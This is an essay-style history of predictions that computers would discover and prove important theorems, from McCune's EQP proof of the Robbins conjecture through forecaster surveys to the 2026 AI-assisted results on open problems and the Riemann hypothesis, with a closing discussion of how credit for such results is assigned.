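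The second condition is weaker, because it follows from c + d = c by applying n to both sides. Both hold in any Boolean algebra, since d can be 0. They are useful because Huntington's equation has to hold for every x and y, whereas after Winker's work a prover only had to find one pair, c and d, that satisfied either condition.

*Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, Argonne National Laboratory, 1996) describes how Winker proved that each of his two conditions is sufficient. He started from the case where some c satisfies c + c = c, used it to prove the first result, and used the first to prove the second. He did this by hand, with insight from the output of automatic provers. Programs later proved both results, and McCune gives the times as 1,902 seconds (about half an hour) for the first and 608,688 seconds (about a week) for the second.

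### How EQP searched

McCune wrote EQP, short for "equational prover", in the early 1990s. Its basic step is to replace equals with equals. Given two equations, it finds a substitution that makes one side of the first match part of the second, then replaces that part with the first equation's other side. This step is the equational counterpart of resolution.

A few steps show how it works. By reordering the terms and renaming the variables, we can write Robbins's equation as n(n(n(a) + b) + n(a + b)) = b. Let u stand for n(n(x) + y). Then:

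1. n(u + n(x + y)) = y (Robbins's equation, with x for a and y for b)
2. n(y + n(x + y + u)) = u (x + y for a and u for b, then line 1)
3. n(u + n(x + y + y + u)) = y (x + y + u for a and y for b, then line 2)

In line 2, the substitution first gives n(n(n(x + y) + u) + n(x + y + u)) = u. Line 1 shows that n(n(x + y) + u) equals y, so the program can replace it with y. Line 3 uses line 2 in the same way.

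The same trick works on line 3, then on the result, and so on for ever, producing a longer equation each time. Each new equation can also combine with all the earlier ones. A prover that followed up every equation would soon run out of memory, so McCune limited the length of the equations that EQP kept.

Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, explains three other ways McCune made the search manageable. EQP used short equations to simplify long ones. It avoided replacements inside an expression that a substitution had just introduced, because it could have made them earlier. It also treated x + y + z and z + x + y as the same expression, so it needed no steps to reorder or regroup terms.

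The drawback of ignoring the order of terms is that two expressions can then match in a huge number of ways. Hurd gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which match in 1,044,569 ways. McCune had EQP use only the simplest matches, which reduced the number to 139.

This last restriction is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it can block every path to a proof. The most famous automatic proof of the century therefore used a heuristic, despite Simon's complaint that theorem provers had given them up. In 1957, though, Simon had in mind heuristics taken from the way people think. McCune didn't get his that way, and no person would consider even 139 ways of matching two short expressions.

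### Eight days in October

McCune gave EQP the three equations and the denial of Winker's second condition, that n(x + y) is never equal to n(x). The program would succeed if it derived any equation that contradicted this denial. He ran fourteen searches with different settings, each lasting several days, for a total of about five weeks of computing. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from December 1996 that summarises a *New York Times* article, dates the start of the successful run to 2 October. The run ended on 10 October, after about eight days on an IBM workstation, and used about 30 megabytes of memory. According to Beeson, nobody noticed until the following day.

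The proof was only fifteen lines long. People checked it by hand, and several independent proof checkers confirmed it. In later runs EQP also derived Huntington's equation directly, so the result no longer depended on Winker's part of the argument.

Wampler-Doty (2026), in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, gives a formal version for the proof checker Isabelle. Lines 2 and 3 above are among its early steps. Further on, it reaches this equation:

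x + x + n(n(x + x + x) + x) = x + x

This has the form c + d = c, so it satisfies Winker's first condition. In ordinary logic, the long expression n(n(x + x + x) + x) means "not (not x or x)", which is always false, and joining a false statement to another statement with "or" doesn't change whether the other is true. A student would see this immediately using the laws of Boolean algebra, but the program could not use those laws because they were what it was trying to prove.

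### Important, new and discovered

Robbins was 81 when the news came out, and Hurd quotes him as saying he was glad to have lived long enough to see it. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 10 December 1996 and reported that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Beeson writes that on that day "Simon's prediction came true".

Beeson's version of the prediction is that computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out "important" and "discover". In that form, the prediction had already come true in 1966 with SAM's lemma, which Beeson mentions in a footnote. If the Robbins theorem was the first to fulfil the prediction, it must have been because it was more important than SAM's lemma.

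The evidence from before 1996 shows that the Robbins problem was hard. Tarski put it in a book, and able people had failed to solve it for some sixty years. Beeson reports some discussion afterwards about whether people had given it their best effort, but none of the critics could produce their own proof.

However, the Robbins problem's difficulty did not make it important. The mailing-list post places it on the fringe between mathematics and mathematical logic. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications, to do with the size of axiom systems, and no known practical ones. No large body of mathematics depended on the answer. McCune also wrote that mathematicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained little insight into the problem, and that every known proof in 2000 was still based on them. Proofs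 that gave so little insight are unlikely to have made the theorem more important.

Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, argues that such a proof need not remain opaque, because people can fill in and understand the computer's proof once they rewrite it in a better notation. This is a fair point about understanding, but the notation came from Kauffman, not the program.

The Robbins theorem falls well short of the standard for the Leibniz Prize. It would be a very unlikely candidate for a Fields Medal, and EQP produced no definitions or techniques that mathematicians could use elsewhere. The problem was arguably no more than a well-known one in a small field.

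The theorem was new by any reasonable standard, because nobody had proved it before, even though Robbins had stated it in the 1930s.

Credit for the discovery is harder to assign. Robbins supplied the statement before there were any electronic computers, and Winker supplied the condition to be proved. McCune adjusted the search after seeing what earlier runs had produced. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune as saying that the solution was automatic in the sense that the user did not know it, but that it was not a simple matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune adjusted general settings, such as the limit on length, but did not hint at steps, so EQP discovered the proof from the axioms to Winker's condition.

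Some people saw no reason to change their minds about machines. In *The Beauty of Chess is Skin Deep*, Dubuque (1996) responded to the news by reposting an old essay on brute force and intuition, and commented that nothing new needed to be said. McCune's claims were modest. According to Hurd, he thought it best to regard a computer as a colleague who is sometimes helpful "but often not".

### Colton's verdict

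Simon Colton, who built programs that form mathematical theories, concluded in a survey published in 2007 that, as of 2002, no theorem that mathematicians accept as important had been both discovered and proved by a computer. He considered the Robbins theorem important, but it did not meet his standard, only because a computer had not discovered it. He also noted that EQP proved it only after people, with some help from programs, had developed a good deal of theory around the problem.

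His examples show how rarely the two achievements came together:

| Result | Source of the statement | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | a person | people, with a computer checking cases |
| Robbins theorem | a person | EQP |
| Inequalities about graphs | Graffiti | mathematicians, where a proof exists |
| A pattern in perfect numbers | NumbersWithNames | Colton and colleagues |
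| A single axiom for group theory | systematic generation of formulas | Otter, a prover from Argonne |
| A fact about quasigroups | HR | HR, which called on Otter for proofs |

Colton's program NumbersWithNames produced a conjecture about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. It conjectured that in binary these numbers consist of a prime number of 1s followed by 0s. The first three, 6, 28 and 496, are 110, 11100 and 111110000. Euler's work explains the pattern for even perfect numbers. He proved that they all have the form 2^(p−1) × (2^p − 1) with p prime, which in binary is p 1s followed by p − 1 0s. The program only compared lists of numbers, so it could not have given this explanation.

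The last two rows of the table meet the forecast's demand for both discovery and proof. The single axiom for groups, with x′ for the inverse of x, is:

x(y(((zz′)(uy)′)x))′ = u

All the usual laws of group theory follow from this one equation. McCune found such axioms by generating formulas exhaustively and having Otter test whether each was equivalent to the standard axioms. Kenneth Kunen later proved that no shorter single axiom exists. The result is neat, but few people who use group theory would want to replace three simple laws with this equation.

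Colton's own program HR did everything the forecast described except prove something important. It invented concepts, looked for patterns in examples and sent its conjectures to Otter. For example, it found that if a multiplication table satisfies (a∗b)∗(b∗a) = a for all a and b, then a∗b and b∗a are always different unless a = b. The proof takes one line: if a∗b = b∗a, then a = (a∗b)∗(b∗a) = (b∗a)∗(a∗b) = b.

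Colton gave several reasons why nobody had yet closed this gap. Researchers had put far more effort into proving theorems than into inventing concepts and conjectures, and most of the programs that did invent them were isolated projects. Mathematicians also showed little interest. Even R. Padmanabhan, whose conjectures Otter had often been the first to prove, never ran the program himself. He sent his conjectures to McCune, who chose the settings, ran Otter and emailed back the proofs.

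Colton thought a computer was unlikely to discover and prove an important theorem in the near future unless mathematicians began to use and improve such tools. He still hoped that better software and a new generation of mathematicians would soon vindicate Simon and Newell.

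## Forecasts made between 2000 and 2023, and the theorems proved since

According to Colton, no computer had both discovered and proved an important theorem by 2002. Few forecasters of the next two decades would have disagreed, but their estimates of when one would do so varied widely. Some expected machines to do research mathematics in the 2020s, others not until the middle of the century or later. Most of these forecasts were too late, whereas most of those made in the 1950s and 1960s had been too early.

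### Gowers, Urban and Szegedy

In 2000 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medallist, asked in part of his essay *Rough Structure and Classification* whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He expected computers to become so good at proving theorems during the coming century that research in pure mathematics would change completely. He also described an intermediate stage in which mathematicians would discuss problems with a computer. In his invented dialogue, a mathematician asks whether every dense enough set of whole numbers contains three equally spaced members. The computer answers yes, because the three could all be the same number, and the mathematician has to rule that out before they can discuss the real question.

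Gowers risked little by setting a date a hundred years away, but he predicted more than Simon and Newell had. He expected machines to become better than mathematicians at proving theorems in general, whereas they had predicted that a machine would prove one theorem.

In 2014 Josef Urban offered bets on what share of the theorems in two large formal libraries, Mizar's and that of Hales's Kepler project, automatic provers would be able to prove. They could then prove about 40%. Urban bet on 60% within ten years and 80% within twenty, using 2014 hardware and the 2014 versions of the libraries. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported a system that proved about 60% of the Mizar theorems, so the first target was met on time for that library. The deadline for the 80% target is 2034. His third bet, that machines would correctly translate half the theorem statements in master's-level textbooks into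 formal language by 2039, was too pessimistic.

All of Urban's theorems already had proofs, so his percentages are little help in predicting when a machine would prove something new. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, also forecast that. In a 2020 paper, he argued that a machine should learn mathematics by reading ordinary papers and textbooks, translating them into formal language and having a proof checker check its attempts. His target date was then 2029. He later moved it up to 2026 for what he called a superhuman AI mathematician. Szegedy had a stake in the answer, because he later founded Math, Inc., the company behind the sphere-packing formalization.

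### Asking thousands of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to find out what the field as a whole expected. In 2016 they surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778.

Grace and colleagues asked about several dozen tasks, giving each respondent a few. One task was to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems. This is close to Colton's reading of the 1958 forecast, but the theorems have to meet a journal's standards rather than be "important", and the task is harder because the machine has to prove them routinely. In 2023 they added a question about long-standing unsolved problems, such as a Millennium Prize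 problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.

| Round | Task | Median wait in years | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | about 34 | 2050 |
| 2016 | prove publishable theorems, including finding them | about 43 | 2059 |
| 2023 | prove publishable theorems, including finding them | about 22 | 2045 |
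| 2023 | solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 27 | 2050 |

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. The dates are therefore slightly earlier than they would be for finished results.

Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the probability of success within fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years. The two versions of the question should produce the same curve, but the second consistently led to later dates. Someone who says there is a 50% chance of success within thirty years when asked for a date may well put the chance at only 30% when asked about thirty years directly. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so their medians combine the answers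 to both versions.

Another change of wording affected the forecasts far more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2016 the median forecast was 45 years for tasks (2061) and 122 years for occupations (2138). In 2023 the medians were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

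If rewording a question can move the median answer by decades, the 43-year forecast for publishable theorems can't have been a firm belief. The respondents were experts in machine learning, not mathematics, and most had probably never thought about the question before the survey.

### Eight per cent or sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of AI, disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps, and wanted a test on which their views gave different odds. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which sets six problems over two days. In February 2022 Christiano wrote up their forecasts. He gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

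In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. This was the last contest that counted for the gold-medal forecasts. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls the result as the headline news of that summer, when AI had matched the best high-school students. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025. The result favored this forecast, because neither system solved the sixth problem. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores.

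The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of two, because he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. Had no AI won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano only slightly, by 92 to 84. Both thought a gold unlikely, and a single unlikely event is weak evidence about whose theory of AI progress is better.

Olympiad problems have known answers that fit on a few pages and need only school mathematics. The gold medals were therefore limited evidence about whether machines could do research, as were the Logic Theorist's proofs of 38 theorems.

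### From the unit distance problem to "The Drop"

This time it took ten months to move on to open problems. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

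In September OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, and the answer was that it can break down. The written proof came with a version in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A successful check of the Lean proof therefore does not show whether the written proof is sound.

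On 6 October OpenAI released so many results at once that mathematicians named the event "The Drop". Accounts differ on the number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 372 problems, Williams gives 706 results, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives 722 manuscripts. The larger figures may include several items for one problem.

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 major open problems, so the roughly 234 full solutions are about 6% of what it tried. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

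Some of the theorems had never been written down by a person. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, in time proportional to n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. The standard method takes time proportional to n × log n. People had long wondered whether a faster method existed, but nobody would have conjectured that exponent. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon.

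Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, which can be found by searching until something turns up. In djbinder's wider count, which covers the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, a fifth of the AI solutions were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human solutions of the past decade.

djbinder also counted how many of the 100 most-discussed problems had fallen. Mathematicians and machines resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. How often papers mention a problem is an imperfect measure of its importance, but it does show what mathematicians cared about before the machines arrived.

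### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2, the sum is about 1.645. Riemann let s be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values of s where the sum does not converge. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It has infinitely many others, all with a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that their real part is always 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line.

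The zeros matter because they determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average pattern. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at a million can be no more than about 550, and the error in counting primes up to any number is generally not much larger than that number's square root. If a zero had real part 0.9, the error for a hundred-digit number could have about ninety digits instead of fifty.

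*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Nobody had to ask whether the hypothesis was important, as people had asked about the Robbins problem.

### "A real stab" in August

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical tests and checked one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

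Mathematicians had shown over the decades that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. Claude raised this bound to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

In outline, Claude constructed a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then applied an inequality that limits the number of each. The simplest inequality of this type applies to a list of numbers with sum S, whose squares add up to Q. If S is positive, at least S²/Q of the numbers must be positive. For example, if the sum is 80 and the squares add up to 100, at least 64 of the numbers are positive. In the same way, one can find a minimum number of zeros on the line from two totals, without locating any of the zeros.

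The ideas behind the proof came from human mathematicians. Hugh Montgomery introduced the techniques in 1973 on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and more recent authors removed that assumption. Claude found that their work could be combined with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already done this, had its copies prove the result again from scratch, and offered to write it up.

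In *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. But he saw no way to get from the result to a proof of the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, because with infinitely many zeros, 100% can still leave exceptions. In the same sense, perfect squares make up 0% of whole numbers, yet there are infinitely many of them.

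Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the result by a more intuitive method and extended it, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. He was building on Claude's proof within two months, whereas mathematicians had learned little from EQP's proof of the Robbins theorem.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, was one of the two mathematicians who examined the August result. On 20 November he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalized version about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, roughly eight times as long as mathlib was in March. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version drafted with Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages,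 and that Alpöge chose not to publish it.

The note made little sense even to experts. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof gave a reason to take it seriously. Checks confirmed that proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that several independently written checkers accept it, and that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in mathlib. The last point removes the worry about mistranslation that remains for many of the October results, because experts had vetted that statement before the proof existed.

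The argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on a curve in a finite number system. His idea was to find a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every point. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m. For example, if d = 1,000 and m = 50, there are at most 20 points. A polynomial vanishes repeatedly at a point when its derivatives also vanish there. The method doesn't carry over directly to the primes because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

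Claude proposed to imitate the repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain would have √X links for the primes up to X, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

He also wrote that he had a strong intuition that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". This came true five days later, on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version passed every check. Explaining the proof is slower.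 Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he found the right situation in which to try them on the real problem. From then on, by his account, Claude did most of the work and "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline begins with a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

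Alpöge's partnership with Claude was closer than most in 2026. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted Alpöge's long, expert guidance of Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The partnership resembles the collaboration behind SAM's lemma of 1966, but Alpöge had a harder task than SAM's mathematician because he had to work out where the proof might be. The programs also differed, since the 1966 one could not have written 17 million lines.

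Almost everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge. Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Anthropic has not released the full logs, so nobody outside can count the failed attempts or see who suggested what. Alpöge works for the company, and his announcement came a day after its stock-market debut. He denies the cynical reading of that timing. None of this affects the proof, which the checkers accepted regardless of who wrote it, but it is a reason not to treat his description of Claude's share as settled. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, also wonders in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

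### How early the results came

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. According to Williams, Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 in the week before the announcement, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz also reproduces an answer in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

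The older forecasts compare with events as follows:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers, 2000: computers overtake mathematicians at proving theorems | by 2099 | arguably in 2026 |
| Survey of 2016: publishable theorems, routinely, including finding them | 2059 | probably in 2026 |
| Survey of 2023: the same task | 2045 | probably in 2026 |
| Survey of 2023: a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | September 2026 |
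| Szegedy: a superhuman AI mathematician | 2029, later 2026 | arguably in 2026 |

The Millennium Prize forecast is the easiest of these to score. The median respondent expected a wait of 27 years, nine times the actual wait of three years. Simon's chess forecast erred in the other direction, since the wait was four times as long as he predicted.

Whether the forecast about publishable theorems came true depends on what "routinely" and "including finding them" mean. Solving six per cent of the problems attempted is not routine success, but 234 theorems in a day is more than any mathematics department produces in a year. People had posed nearly all of those problems, so the case that machines can also find theorems rests more on the August result and on what came later. Neuroskeptic mentions serious proofs that AI agents produced in late November with no human input.

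Szegedy's date was the most accurate, and djbinder calls the current systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. But "superhuman" is a loose word, and Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof suggests that a good mathematician could still contribute in November 2026. Szegedy was also largely right about the method, since the successful systems had learned from ordinary mathematical writing and used a proof checker to catch their mistakes.

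### The 1958 forecast, seven decades later

After EQP's proof of 1996, two of Simon and Newell's terms were still in dispute, "important" and "discover". Four results of 2026 supply what was missing, though not all in the same way:

| Result | Who supplied the statement | Who found the proof | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Erdős, whose guess the model showed to be wrong | OpenAI's model | yes, to specialists |
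| 67.2% of the zeros, August | Claude | Claude | yes, to specialists |
| Navier–Stokes, September | mathematicians | OpenAI's model | beyond dispute |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | beyond dispute |

If "discover" only means finding a proof, the forecast came true in May, when a machine settled the unit distance conjecture. Specialists had worked on it for decades, so it passes the test of how people regarded the problem beforehand.

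On Colton's reading, the machine must also come up with the statement. The best candidate is then the August result, which Claude found when Sumner had asked for something else entirely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that the result was evidence of AI doing research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Unlike SAM V, Claude also identified the result as new, and it checked the literature to make sure.

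People had invented this record and had been improving it for decades, so any figure above 41.6% would have been a new result. But mathematicians choose their theorems in much the same way, and the proof of the 41.6% figure still counts as a discovery. No machine has yet invented a whole new question whose answer matters as much as the Riemann hypothesis.

The August result came almost 69 years after the speech in Pittsburgh, so on the stricter reading Simon and Newell were off by a factor of nearly seven. They had also expected people to program the machine's heuristics, but Claude learned whatever heuristics it uses from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by mathematicians. This is closer to Simon's idea of how a mathematician works than to the logicians' exhaustive procedures.

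### Whose theorem is it?

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon listed their program, the Logic Theorist, as an author of a note and could not get it published. Mathematicians are now divided over whether a program should get credit for a result. Since June 2026, thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for people on the grounds that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

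Gowers, who had predicted something like this in 2000, disagreed in July. He granted that OpenAI's model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics on the unit distance conjecture. But the solution itself had not been credited to a human, he wrote, "and nor should it be in my view". Both sides have a point, since neither Montgomery nor Bombieri found the August result, but it would have been impossible without them.

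The companies credit authorship in three different ways, according to Quanta Magazine. Since May, OpenAI has signed its results "OpenAI", with no individual names. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers and their academic partners. David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, explains that none of these is quite satisfactory, because a language model can do some of the things authorship has always involved but not all. An author had the idea, wrote the text, can answer questions about it, takes responsibility for mistakes and earns a reputation from it.

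The August paper credits each role separately. It names Claude (2026) as its author and attributes the argument and its verification to Claude. It credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman rederived the argument independently and "take responsibility for its communication". This is more informative than a list of names, although it is Anthropic's description of its own product.

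Some mathematicians object to the work itself, not just to the names on it. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, who wants AI companies to behave better in other respects, dismissed this complaint. He imagined Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all these bizarre new identities.

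Persiflage expects today's disputes over credit to look strange soon, and agrees with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who proves theorems for personal glory is in the wrong place or time. Younger mathematicians may find this harder to accept, since they still need a reputation to get a job. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and Johannes Schmitt, who also helped write the declaration, says some people conceal it. A new preprint server, Hexagon, requires a person to take responsibility for every paper and to state how much of it an AI wrote. Contributors must also say how much of it they understand.
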